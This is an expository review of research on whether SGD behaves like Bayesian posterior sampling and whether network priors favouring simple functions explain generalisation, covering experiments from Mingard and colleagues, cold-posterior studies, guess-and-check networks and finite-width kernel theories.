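For a fixed architecture and a training set D without label noise, P_SGD(f | D) is the probability that SGD, started from random weights, ends at a network that computes f. P_B(f | D) is the posterior probability of f, which is P(f)/P(D) if f fits the training data and 0 if it doesn't. To sample from this posterior, a learner could repeatedly draw random weights and keep the first network that gets every training example right. SGD draws random weights only once and then adjusts them. The two probabilities need not agree, because P_B(f |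 D) measures how much of the parameter space that fits the data computes f, while P_SGD(f | D) measures how many starting points lead to f.

### Counting the functions that SGD finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, including Louis and Skalse (later a critic of singular learning theory), estimated both probabilities. Their main test used a training set of 10,000 MNIST images, split into even and odd digits. Nobody can list a network's answers on all possible images, so they identified each function by its answers on 100 test images. With two possible answers per image, 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, functions fit the training set.

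To estimate P_SGD, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons a million times. They stopped each run as soon as an epoch (one pass through the training data) ended with perfect training accuracy, and counted how often each function appeared. To estimate P_B, they drew a million samples from the posterior of the corresponding infinite-width Gaussian process.

The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each distribution. The two probability estimates for these functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

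The team found similar correlations for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, for an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) on film reviews, and for a small data set about the ionosphere. They also tried the SGD variants Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop. For the cases that needed more compute, they trained as few as 10,000 networks. The match was looser with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, perhaps because they then had to estimate P_B by expectation propagation.

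They attribute the agreement to huge differences in how much parameter space each function takes up. If one function takes up billions of times more than another, more starting points probably lead to it, whatever the details of the optimiser. They compare this with evolution, which tends to reach the RNA shapes that random sequences produce most often before it reaches others.

If this explanation is right, the agreement should weaken when the posterior favours a few functions less strongly, and it did. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images strengthened the bias and tightened the correlation. Randomising 20% of the training labels weakened both. With those labels, the trained networks had a mean error of 13.4% on a test set of 50 images, compared with 5.80% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found covered 99.3% of the Gaussian-process draws but only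 24.3% of the training runs. So about three-quarters of the trained networks computed functions that never appeared in the posterior sample, which is a serious exception because the theory is meant to explain what networks do with corrupted labels.

### Differences that the posterior cannot describe

Mingard and colleagues concede that training settings cause "second order" differences. With Adam and cross-entropy loss on MNIST, the mean test error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images, 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the step size for batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14%. The posterior is the same in all four cases. With squared-error loss, however, larger batches improved generalisation.

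Whether these differences are small depends on the question. Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from the question of how tuning makes them generalise better, and claim to answer only the first. A change in error from 1.13% to 2.67% is tiny next to 30 orders of magnitude in probability, but it matters to an engineer because it more than doubles the number of mistakes.

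Comparing test errors alone can also hide large differences in which functions two learners find. The lazy infinite-width limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps has a mean error of 1.69%, between the errors of SGD and the Gaussian process. Yet ten million samples from this limit did not include the functions found in 34.2% of the SGD runs.

Mingard and colleagues could not use a large test set, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of samples needed. They could compare only the most common functions, and all their tasks had two classes. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the estimate of the posterior requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. This objection is only partly fair. The SGD runs used finite networks, but Mingard and colleagues deliberately chose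 wide ones to stay close to the infinite-width limit. Their results leave open what happens in narrower networks, or in networks whose features change a lot during training.

### Cold posteriors

Another way to test the resemblance is to sample the posterior of a finite network and see how well it predicts. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, did this for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and for an LSTM on film reviews. They sampled weights θ with probability density proportional to

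exp(−U(θ)/T)

where U(θ) is minus the logarithm of the likelihood times the prior, and T is a temperature. T = 1 gives the true posterior. A lower temperature sharpens it, as if the learner had seen every training example 1/T times. If one setting of the weights has three times the density of another at T = 1, it has about 59,000 times the density at T = 0.1.

Predictions averaged over the true posterior were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD, which reached 92.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Cooling the posterior improved the averaged predictions, which researchers call the cold posterior effect. They improved markedly below a temperature of T = 0.1, and were still better than SGD's at T = 0.0001. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

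The result is relevant to SGD because averaging networks' predictions never gives a higher cross-entropy than the average of the individual networks' cross-entropies. If the averaged prediction has a higher cross-entropy than an SGD-trained network, so does a typical single draw from the posterior, and the SGD network is therefore not a typical draw. The sampling method is a version of SGD with added noise. At temperature T = 0 and without its refinements, it becomes ordinary SGD with momentum, so SGD is at the cold end of the same family of methods.

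Wenzel and colleagues looked for the cause in the sampling, the likelihood and the prior. Their sampler passed its accuracy checks and agreed with a more exact method on small synthetic problems. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because networks drawn from it tended to put nearly all CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect. They also tested whether sampling destroys an advantage SGD gets from its starting weights. They trained a network with SGD, ran the sampler for 500 epochs, and then switched back to SGD. The network recovered its original accuracy, so SGD could still reach good solutions from where the sampler had left the weights.

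For the film reviews, the comparison favoured SGD because its figures came from the epoch with the best test result. However, this cannot explain why cooling improved the posterior's own predictions.

### Sampling the posterior at great expense

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape in which probable weights lie low. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position so that, in the long run, the samples follow the posterior. Each step requires computing the gradient over the whole training set. A single sample can take as much computation as tens of thousands of epochs of training, so the team spread the work over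 512 of Google's specialised processors.

They used nearly the same two networks as Wenzel and colleagues but did not augment the data with flipped or shifted copies of the images. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were significantly better than those of standard training, and also better than those of deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks. They found little evidence of a cold posterior effect and attributed most of the effect to data augmentation. Augmentation trains the network on many versions of each image, but the likelihood counts each image only once. Cooling raises that count, which may partly correct the mismatch.

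Augmentation cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect, because the film-review model of Wenzel and colleagues did not use it. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that each of the three factors in its title can produce the effect alone. Curation means keeping only examples with clear labels, which makes the data cleaner than the likelihood assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) still described the conditions for the effect as hard to identify. Most likely, cold posteriors indicate a poor match between the assumed model and the data, and this mismatch can arise in several ways.

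It is also uncertain whether the compute-intensive samples represent the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues ran several independent chains of samples and compared the spread of predictions between chains with the spread within each. By a standard criterion, the chains agreed on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 and 98% of those for the film reviews, but they disagreed badly on some individual weights. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the CIFAR-10 samples and found that the accuracy of different chains differed by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted image. One of the three chains was less robust than the other two on every corruption tested. The chains may therefore have explored different parts of the posterior.

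Even if the samples are accurate, good predictions from the posterior don't show that SGD samples from it. Averaging many networks usually improves predictions, and a single draw might still predict worse than an SGD network. The comparison with deep ensembles is more relevant because each member is an ordinary network trained from a different start. Their predictions were about as close to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a standard noisy-gradient sampler's were, and closer than those of variational inference, a common way to approximate a posterior. Repeated ordinary training therefore approximated the posterior about as well as some methods designed to do so, though none of them approximated it closely.

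### Removing the noise, then the gradient

One argument that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling is that its random choice of batches adds noise, and gradient descent with the right kind of noise samples from a posterior. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping and colleagues tested whether this noise matters for generalisation by training on all the data at every step. They matched SGD's performance on a popular image benchmark, though training took far longer and, as Peleg and Hein note, they also added explicit regularisation. The result counts against theories that rely on noise alone, but it does not show that gradients are unnecessary, because full-batch training still follows them.

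In a 2023 paper, Chiang and colleagues removed the gradient as well, drawing random weights until a network fitted all the training examples. This procedure, which they called "guess and check", samples directly from the posterior of a finite network, without the Gaussian-process approximation. They found that these networks generalised about as well as SGD networks with a similar normalised loss. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that solutions that generalise well take up much more of parameter space than solutions that don't, and that SGD's own bias is secondary.

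*Neural Redshift* (2024) reinterprets this result sympathetically. The guessed networks still generalised with a different loss, but not when a specially built "unbiased" architecture replaced the ordinary one. The important factor is therefore how weights map to functions, which fits the evidence that random networks favour simple functions.

Peleg and Hein found less support for the idea that SGD behaves like Bayesian sampling. They repeated the experiment with 2,000 small convolutional networks and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guessing reached 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guessing stayed about the same.

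The original starting weights were so large that the network's outputs were large too. By the time SGD classified every training image correctly, the loss was tiny and the gradients had nearly vanished, so training practically stopped with the decision boundary still close to the training images. The scale of the weights does not affect guessing, because multiplying a layer by a positive number does not change which class a ReLU network chooses. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guessing had found. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but SGD still improved them in almost all cases. Like the switching experiment of Wenzel and colleagues, this suggests that gradient training moves away from typical posterior samples towards better solutions.

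They then varied the size of the networks. Widening them improved SGD's accuracy but left the accuracy of guessing mostly unchanged, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Adding layers consistently hurt guessing and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it, so they attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps guessed networks too, but they had compared networks whose losses were similar after dividing by the size of the weights. That normalisation does not make losses comparable between networks of different widths, and another normalisation reversed the trend.

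These experiments all used training sets of at most 32 images. Coin flips would label 32 images correctly about once in 4.3 billion tries. Random networks do better, but guessing until one fits still becomes infeasible with many more examples. Peleg and Hein say that depth may help when there is enough data.

### Does the gap close with more data?

By 2026, researchers could study random networks that fit the training data without guessing weights until some worked. In an early example, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) measured volumes in parameter space for a small network that separates points on spirals. Among the networks with no training error, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth. In 2026 Yang and colleagues estimated volumes with methods from molecular dynamics. For many tasks, typical networks with a low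 training loss generalised at least as well as networks trained with highly tuned SGD, though in one example their advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very little training data and Yang and colleagues much more. They studied the range in between with the Wang–Landau algorithm, using convolutional networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1. The algorithm walks through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps an estimate g of how many networks have each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, and accepts a move with probability

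min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

where A′ and Q′ are the accuracies after the move. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, which drives the walk towards combinations it has visited less often. When the visits have evened out, g gives the relative numbers of networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

The figures below are test accuracies for the simplest of the three architectures, which has about 76,000 weights. The random column gives the most common accuracy among all networks that fit the training data.

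| Data set | Training images | Random network | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The advantage of full-batch gradient descent shrank from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27.1 to 9.1 on Fashion-MNIST. Most of the other gaps also shrank, though not always steadily. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein with Yang and colleagues, and it fits the tighter correlation that Mingard and colleagues saw with larger training sets. The table is also consistent with Geiping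 and colleagues' account of noise, since full-batch training did better than SGD in every row.

The gap clearly narrows in percentage points as the training set grows, but this overstates the trend because every method makes fewer errors with more data. On MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. With the other two architectures, the ratio also rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST. Networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones, as Pakman and colleagues acknowledge, and 600 images is a small training set. None of these experiments used a large language model.

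### A guarantee for random networks

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, approached the question with a proof. They consider a ReLU network with D layers of W neurons, draw its weights uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples to within a small tolerance, and ask how often it is wrong by more than this tolerance on new inputs. If a much smaller network with d layers of w neurons could describe the data, the error is, with high probability, at most about

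w·d·W·D / n

apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof embeds the small network in the large one. In each layer, the w neurons that copy the small network must have incoming weights near particular values, which restricts about w·W weights. Most of the layer's roughly W² weights remain free, so a single solution in the small network corresponds to a large volume of solutions in the large network. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 5, about 50,000 of more than four million weights are restricted. The proof covers continuous weights, which is an important step because earlier proofs for deep networks required weights that take only a limited set of values.

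The theorem shows that a network can generalise without help from an optimiser, provided that the data have a simple enough explanation. It is much less useful for predicting error rates. The omitted factors are large, and if a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the guarantee is proportional to W·ε. For a network 1,000 neurons wide, the guarantee is therefore uninformative unless far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. The theorem also does not compare random networks with trained ones, so SGD could do better or worse than the average the theorem describes.

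### How close is close enough?

SGD can differ substantially from the posterior without weakening a generalisation bound much. Suppose SGD reaches no function more than ten times as often as posterior sampling would. This adds at most ln 10, or about 2.3, to the penalty ln(1/P(D)) in the PAC-Bayes bound. In the earlier example with 10,000 training images and a penalty of 1,000, the bound rises from 9.63% to 9.65%. Mingard and colleagues measured agreement on only 100 test images, and the discrepancy could grow over more images. Even if it reached a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ over 10,000 images, the bound would be 11.7%.

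The same factor of ten matters far more for the actual error, because it would allow SGD to have up to ten times the posterior's mean error, or about 16% instead of 1.61% on the MNIST task. SGD did much better than that, but no one could have predicted this from the posterior alone. Agreement within a factor of ten is therefore enough to explain why networks do much better than guessing on cleanly labelled data, but not to choose a batch size or predict whether a network's error will be 1% or 3%. In the experiment with 20% random labels, even the assumption behind the bound appears to fail, since most of the training runs ended at functions that never appeared in a large posterior sample.

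Some theories might need only a weaker claim. In the forum exchange that followed *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a researcher sympathetic to singular learning theory predicted that the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD would prove less profound than it now seems. He granted that some proposed direct connections between the two are false, but he expected the posterior probabilities of whole regions of parameter space to determine, to a significant degree, where SGD runs go. Many qualitative conclusions from the Bayesian picture would then apply to SGD too. He said this had yet to be shown.

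Others in the exchange insisted that SGD differs meaningfully from Bayesian learning. One critic also argued that in a heavily overparameterised network, the weights that compute a given function do not form a small neighbourhood around any one point, so measuring the surroundings of a trained network may not reveal the function's total share of parameter space. He added that a Bayesian network probably does not always generalise well, giving as an example the weight scaling that leads to a Gaussian process. The posterior of Mingard and colleagues is based on that scaling and did generalise well when classifying digits as odd or even, so the objection must concern harder tasks.

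To test the prediction, researchers would have to choose the regions before training and say how closely the counts should match. Mingard and colleagues have already run the test for regions defined as sets of weights that give the same answers on 100 test images. The prediction did well with clean labels but badly when a fifth of the labels were random.

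## Can a Bayesian account say in advance which networks will generalise?

Even if SGD sampled perfectly from the posterior, a Bayesian theorist would still have to show, before looking at the test results, that the posterior favours functions that generalise. Critics think that appealing to a good prior only restates the puzzle. They also suspect that a theorist can always find a prior to fit whatever happened.

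### What a fair test requires

When labels are noise-free, a network drawn from the posterior generalises well on average only if the prior gives accurate functions most of the probability among those that fit the training data. So saying that networks generalise because their prior favours the right functions nearly restates the fact that they generalise. An explanation also has to cover why an architecture has such a prior and why that prior suits the data.

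An extreme case shows the worry about refutation. Zhang and colleagues trained a network that memorised 50,000 random labels. A theorist who had seen the result could choose a prior that gives the memorised function a probability of 1. The marginal likelihood would then be as high as possible, even though the network does no better than guessing on new images. No one would openly choose such a prior, but smaller adjustments are easy. In experiments by Valle Pérez and colleagues, whether MNIST came out as easier or harder than fashion-MNIST depended on the choice of weight variance.

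Roberts, Yaida and Hanin argue in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) that Bayesian model comparison needs no subjective preference for simple models, because the ratio of two marginal likelihoods already penalises needless complexity. This is true of the choice between models, but each marginal likelihood still depends on a prior over the functions within the model, which somebody has to choose.

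In a fair test, the theorist works out the prior from the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights, both of which the experimenter chooses, and makes a prediction before anyone trains the network. A better test is to weaken the prior deliberately and predict how much worse the networks will generalise. If the networks with the weaker prior generalised just as well, the account would be wrong. This test was not possible in the simplicity-bias experiments of 2018, because changing the distribution of the weights barely changed the prior. Some other property of the networks might therefore have caused their good performance.

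### Weakening the prior on purpose

Chris Mingard, Henry Rees, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis found a way to do it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They replaced the usual ReLU units with tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, and varied the standard deviation σ of the starting weights. When σ is small, each layer brings the signals from two similar inputs closer together, so a random network usually gives both the same answer. Physicists call this the ordered regime. When σ is large, each layer magnifies the difference until similar inputs get unrelated answers. This is the chaotic regime. In infinitely deep networks, the change between regimes comes at σ = 1. With the ten layers used here, it is gradual, and the prior starts to change noticeably at about σ = 1.5.

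The networks had seven yes-or-no inputs, as in 2018, and 40 neurons per layer. The team drew 100 million sets of weights for each value of σ and recorded which function each set produced. With σ = 1, the prior was almost the same as for ReLU networks. With σ = 8, the preference for simple functions was weaker, but the team estimates that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

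Even that is too weak, because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has the same total probability. If the probability instead falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total grows as 2^(0.2K), and functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as probable as functions of complexity 20. The network then nearly always computes a complex function, even though any particular simple function is more probable than any particular complex one. The measured totals were nearly flat for σ = 1 and rose steeply with complexity for σ = 8.

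The team then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64, using 1,000 random initialisations for each target function. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and picking one at random gives an error of 50%. The σ = 1 networks made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 networks on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. The function that the σ = 1 networks found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks typically found a more complex one.

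In another experiment, the team discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a chosen limit. Once the limit was above the target's complexity, the error of a learner with no preference among the functions that fit grew in proportion to the limit. The error of the σ = 1 networks hardly changed, because they rarely found complex functions anyway. One would expect this from the weighted bounds of learning theory.

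### Predicting what SGD will find

To predict the outcome of training, the team needed a likelihood as well as a prior. For the likelihood they took the chance (1 − ε)ⁿ from the classical bound, where ε is the fraction of all inputs that the function gets wrong. Nobody can calculate a posterior probability for each of 2¹²⁸ functions, so the team grouped them by complexity:

P(K | D) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)ⁿ

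Here P(K) is the total prior probability of complexity K, and the average runs over the five most accurate functions found at that complexity. The team found these functions by checking every function that differs from the target on up to five inputs and sampling the rest. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

The formula is a rough approximation. For a function that is wrong on 8 of the 128 inputs, it gives a 1.6% chance of fitting 64 training examples. The exact chance is 0.3%, because the experiment never uses the same input twice, so all eight errors have to fall among the 64 inputs left out of training.

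Even so, the predicted distribution of complexities closely matched the one SGD produced, for both values of σ, for simple and complex targets, and for training sets of different sizes. This was a real test of the theory. The calculation used a prior from untrained networks and no information about SGD, and a mismatch at σ = 8 would have counted against the theory.

However, the team predicted the complexity of the learned function rather than its test error. The calculation also uses the target's outputs on all 128 inputs, including the 64 not used in training, because ε depends on them. A theorist can therefore use the formula to predict the result of training on a known target, but not to find out whether a network will generalise when the target is unknown.

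In a small experiment reported in the preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks with five inputs on a target that is simple but has an unusually low prior probability. If only simplicity mattered, the networks should have learned the target easily. They struggled with it, as its low prior probability implies.

### Does σ change only the prior?

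The size of the starting weights also affects training. Peleg and Hein had shown that large starting weights can harm SGD without affecting random guessing. A critic could therefore blame the σ = 8 networks' failures on poor training.

ReLU networks provide a control because their prior barely changes with σ. If the prior determines generalisation, their accuracy should barely change either. The published *Peer Review File* reports the outcome in a reply to a referee. With cross-entropy loss, ReLU networks still generalised well as σ increased. With squared-error loss they got worse, as tanh networks did, although their prior had hardly changed. The team's explanation is that the scale of the last layer matters more when the outputs have to match targets of a fixed size. That is plausible, but it means that something other than the prior over functions affected generalisation. For the tanh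 networks, the matching prediction is good evidence that the prior was the main influence on generalisation.

No such prediction exists for real images. The team trained fully connected networks with 200 neurons per layer on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until they fitted every label. Test error rose with σ and with the number of layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. The team compared priors using the critical sample ratio, the fraction of images for which the network's answer changes somewhere within a small box around the image. Random MNIST networks with σ = 2 had a much higher ratio than those with σ = 1. When the team corrupted 25% or 50% of the training labels, the advantage of the networks with the stronger bias shrank, as it had on complex Boolean targets. These results fit the theory, but the team could not calculate the likelihood for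 data of this size, so it could predict only the direction of each effect. The effect of σ on training may also explain the results.

### What the referees disputed

One referee rejected the paper twice, calling the small Boolean network "extremely unrealistic" and proposing a new title that would restrict the claim to ten-layer networks with seven inputs. The team answered that physicists learned about magnetism from the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, even though the model leaves out nearly everything about real materials. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterised networks don't overfit and called for simplified analogies of this kind. The small network can compute all 2¹²⁸ functions and can easily overfit, so Breiman's question applies to it. The team also added a system with 128 inputs. In that system, ordinary networks generalised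 on simple functions, networks with slightly larger σ did not generalise at all, and none could learn complex functions.

This is a good defence of studying small models. But the Ising model is valued because some of the numbers calculated from it hold for real magnets near their critical temperature. Nobody has yet shown that a number calculated from the Boolean network holds for an image classifier.

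Another referee liked the approach but twice asked for a statistical comparison of the predicted and measured distributions, which the team eventually added. A third raised the most interesting objection, asking why the basic question was still open when theorists can already calculate the test error of infinitely wide networks. Their calculation uses how well the task aligns with the network's kernel, the function that gives the covariance of its outputs on any two inputs.

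The team replied that these calculations give the size of the error but don't explain why a task and a network align. They argued that explaining this requires considering all the functions the network could have learned but didn't. Their objection to kernel theory is the same one that critics make about priors. The team's answer is that, as functions become more complex, the prior falls fast enough to cancel the growth in their number.

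That does more than restate the puzzle, because complexity is defined without reference to test error and the argument specifies how strong the bias must be. But it doesn't explain why ordinary networks have a bias of that strength. The limit from algorithmic information theory applies equally to the σ = 8 network, so it cannot explain the difference. The theory of order and chaos explains part of it by showing when similar inputs get similar answers. The near-perfect cancellation at σ = 1 is still known only from measurement, not predicted by theory.

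### Where the infinite-width prior falls short

Experiments have also forced Bayesian theorists to change their theories. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reported that the best network in its search had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that fitted the data, whereas the Occam factor in its simplest form suggests that the smallest should generalise best. The paper suggested that the usual approximation misses how fast the volume of good solutions grows with width. The infinite-width Gaussian process avoids this problem.

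*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) then compared Gaussian processes with trained networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracies. "Basic" means a small constant step size and no regularisation. "Tuned" means augmented data, weight decay, larger steps and early stopping. Pooling averages a convolutional network's signals over all positions in the image.

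| Architecture | One network, basic | Average of 64 networks, basic | Gaussian process | One network, tuned | Gaussian process, augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | 58% | 58.6% | 67.4% | 62.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.7% | 67% | 66.7% | 83.0% | 73.2% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.3% | 84% | 78.0% | 86.5% | 84.8% |

A Gaussian process averages over its whole posterior, so the average of 64 networks is the fairer comparison. For the two architectures without pooling, the Gaussian process matches that average to within about a point. It beats single networks mainly because averaging removes the random variation between training runs. With pooling, the averaged networks are about six points ahead. With normal training, every architecture outperforms its Gaussian process, even though the Gaussian process also benefited from a preprocessing step.

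The account seems to be missing feature learning, which the Gaussian-process limit rules out. Convolutional networks apply the same small detectors at every position in an image, but without pooling, this sharing provably makes no difference to the outputs in the infinite limit. When Lee and colleagues shifted the test images, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one, while a narrower one trained with weight decay lost much less. The Gaussian-process prior therefore leaves out a property that engineers chose these networks for.

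In their reply to the referees, Mingard's team described further work in which many SGD-trained classifiers reduced the features in the last layer to roughly one per class. They treated this feature learning as a refinement, because infinitely wide networks, which keep all their initial features, usually generalise almost as well. That is fair for the fully connected networks in the table. But for the convolutional network without pooling, the Gaussian process makes 1.6 times as many errors as the tuned network, and the gap is much larger on some tasks. For example, if the target is a cubic function of a single direction in a 100-dimensional space, a prior that treats all directions alike has to spread its probability over about 170,000 cubic coefficients, whereas a network that finds the direction needs to learn about 100 numbers.

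### Putting finite width back

Several groups of physicists have revised the theory by calculating the posterior for finite networks. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* starts from the infinite-width limit and adds corrections in powers of one over the width. Other groups let the width and the number of training examples grow together.

In 2021 Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky solved this problem for deep linear networks. The case of one hidden layer is short enough to work through. Let the network have N hidden neurons with output weights a₁, …, a_N drawn from a bell curve with variance 1. For fixed output weights, its outputs on the training inputs have an exactly Gaussian distribution with the matrix uK, where K is the matrix of the infinite network and

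u = (a₁² + … + a_N²) / N

Before training, u is close to 1 in a wide network, which gives back the Gaussian process. The training data can move it. If the network fits n labels y exactly, with n no larger than the number of input dimensions, then for large n and N the most probable value of u satisfies

1 − u = (n/N)(1 − r/u), where r = yᵀK⁻¹y / n

The number r is about 1 for labels that are typical of the prior and larger for labels that are improbable under it. When N is much larger than n, u stays near 1. When n = N and r = 4, u is 2, so the data have doubled the scale of the prior. This doubles the variance around the average prediction but leaves the average unchanged, because the average depends on ratios of covariances, in which u cancels. Rescaling therefore corrects the predicted spread between networks but can't explain how a network finds a useful direction in the data.

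That requires the kernel to change shape as well as size. In 2023, Inbar Seroussi, Gadi Naveh and Zohar Ringel proposed a way to calculate this change. In their theory, the signals in each layer remain nearly Gaussian, but their covariances adapt to the training labels, and the layers influence one another only through these covariances. This leaves a manageable set of equations to solve for covariances that are consistent across all layers. The result is again a Gaussian process, but with a kernel that depends on the data.

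Noa Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel applied the method to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, predicts badly on new data for a long time, and then improves suddenly. They studied a cubic target like the one above and modular addition. According to their calculation, the weights of the hidden neurons at first form a single bell curve. Past a threshold, some neurons line up with the target's direction while the others stay where they were. The predicted distribution of weights agreed well with the distribution in networks trained by noisy gradient descent. The infinite-width theory predicts a single bell curve on both sides of the threshold, so this measurement distinguishes the two theories.

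The calculation describes where training eventually settles. It makes a long delay plausible, because a network could remain in a memorising state after a generalising one has become more probable, much as water can stay liquid below freezing until a crystal forms. Predicting how many steps the delay lasts would require a theory of the path that training takes.

In 2025 Rubin, Kirsten Fischer and others combined rescaled and adaptive kernels in one framework. They found that for the average output of a linear network, adaptation reduces to rescaling, as in the example above. But the weights still change direction, which a theory with only a rescaled kernel does not describe. The mean-field account of modular addition that Vaintrob defended in 2026 has a similar aim.

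### Can experiments still refute the theory?

The newer theories are a legitimate response to the failure of the Gaussian process, although a sceptic might say that theorists evaded the failure by changing the prior, as critics predicted. The prior on the weights stayed the same. The Gaussian process was always an approximation to the prior of a finite network, and the newer theories approximate the posterior of the same network more accurately. Their kernels depend on the training labels, as any posterior does, but not on the test results. They also made a new prediction, about the distribution of weights, that could have turned out false.

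This defence is limited because these theories are usually compared with networks trained for a long time by gradient descent with added noise, a procedure designed to sample from the posterior. Agreement shows that the physicists did the calculation correctly, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary SGD, which stops early and is not guaranteed to sample from the posterior. If a prediction failed for an SGD-trained network, theorists could blame the training method, unless they had stated beforehand which methods the prediction covers.

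The assumptions about data are harder to remove. In the Boolean experiments, the team chose targets of known complexity, and Rubin and colleagues also chose their targets. The argument works for photographs only if the true labelling is simple in the sense that the prior favours. Mingard and colleagues cite some independent evidence for this, in the form of estimates that MNIST images vary in only about 15 effective dimensions out of 784 pixels, and CIFAR-10 images in about 35 out of 3,072 pixel values. But these estimates describe only the images, so they would be the same if all the labels were replaced with random ones, in which case no network could generalise.

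The published paper also suggests reversing the argument and treating the success of neural networks in science as evidence that nature is simple in the way the networks' prior requires. That may be right, but the same success can't then serve as evidence that the prior explains generalisation. To avoid this circularity, researchers need a measure of a real labelling's complexity that doesn't depend on how well networks learn it. The Lempel–Ziv measure does this for strings of 128 digits. For images, the team had to use the critical sample ratio, which it computed from the networks' own answers.

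## Theories of generalisation that experiments overturned or revised

Theorists revised the infinite-width Bayesian theory after trained networks outperformed it. Experiments weakened some other explanations of generalisation more severely. The replies from defenders of those explanations matter as much as the experimental results, because a theory that survives only with a narrower claim explains less.

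### Bounds that grew while test error fell

After the random-label experiment, many theorists kept the classical method and applied it to fewer functions. The method, uniform convergence, limits the difference between training and test error for every function in a class at once. SGD reaches only some of the functions that a network can compute, so theorists tried to describe this smaller set, usually by the size of the trained weights. For a network with d layers and n training examples, a typical bound was proportional to

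(s₁ · s₂ · … · s_d) · Δ / (γ√n)

Here s_k is the spectral norm of layer k, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. Δ measures how far training moved the weights from their starting values, and γ is the margin by which the correct class outscores the next-highest class on nearly all the training examples.

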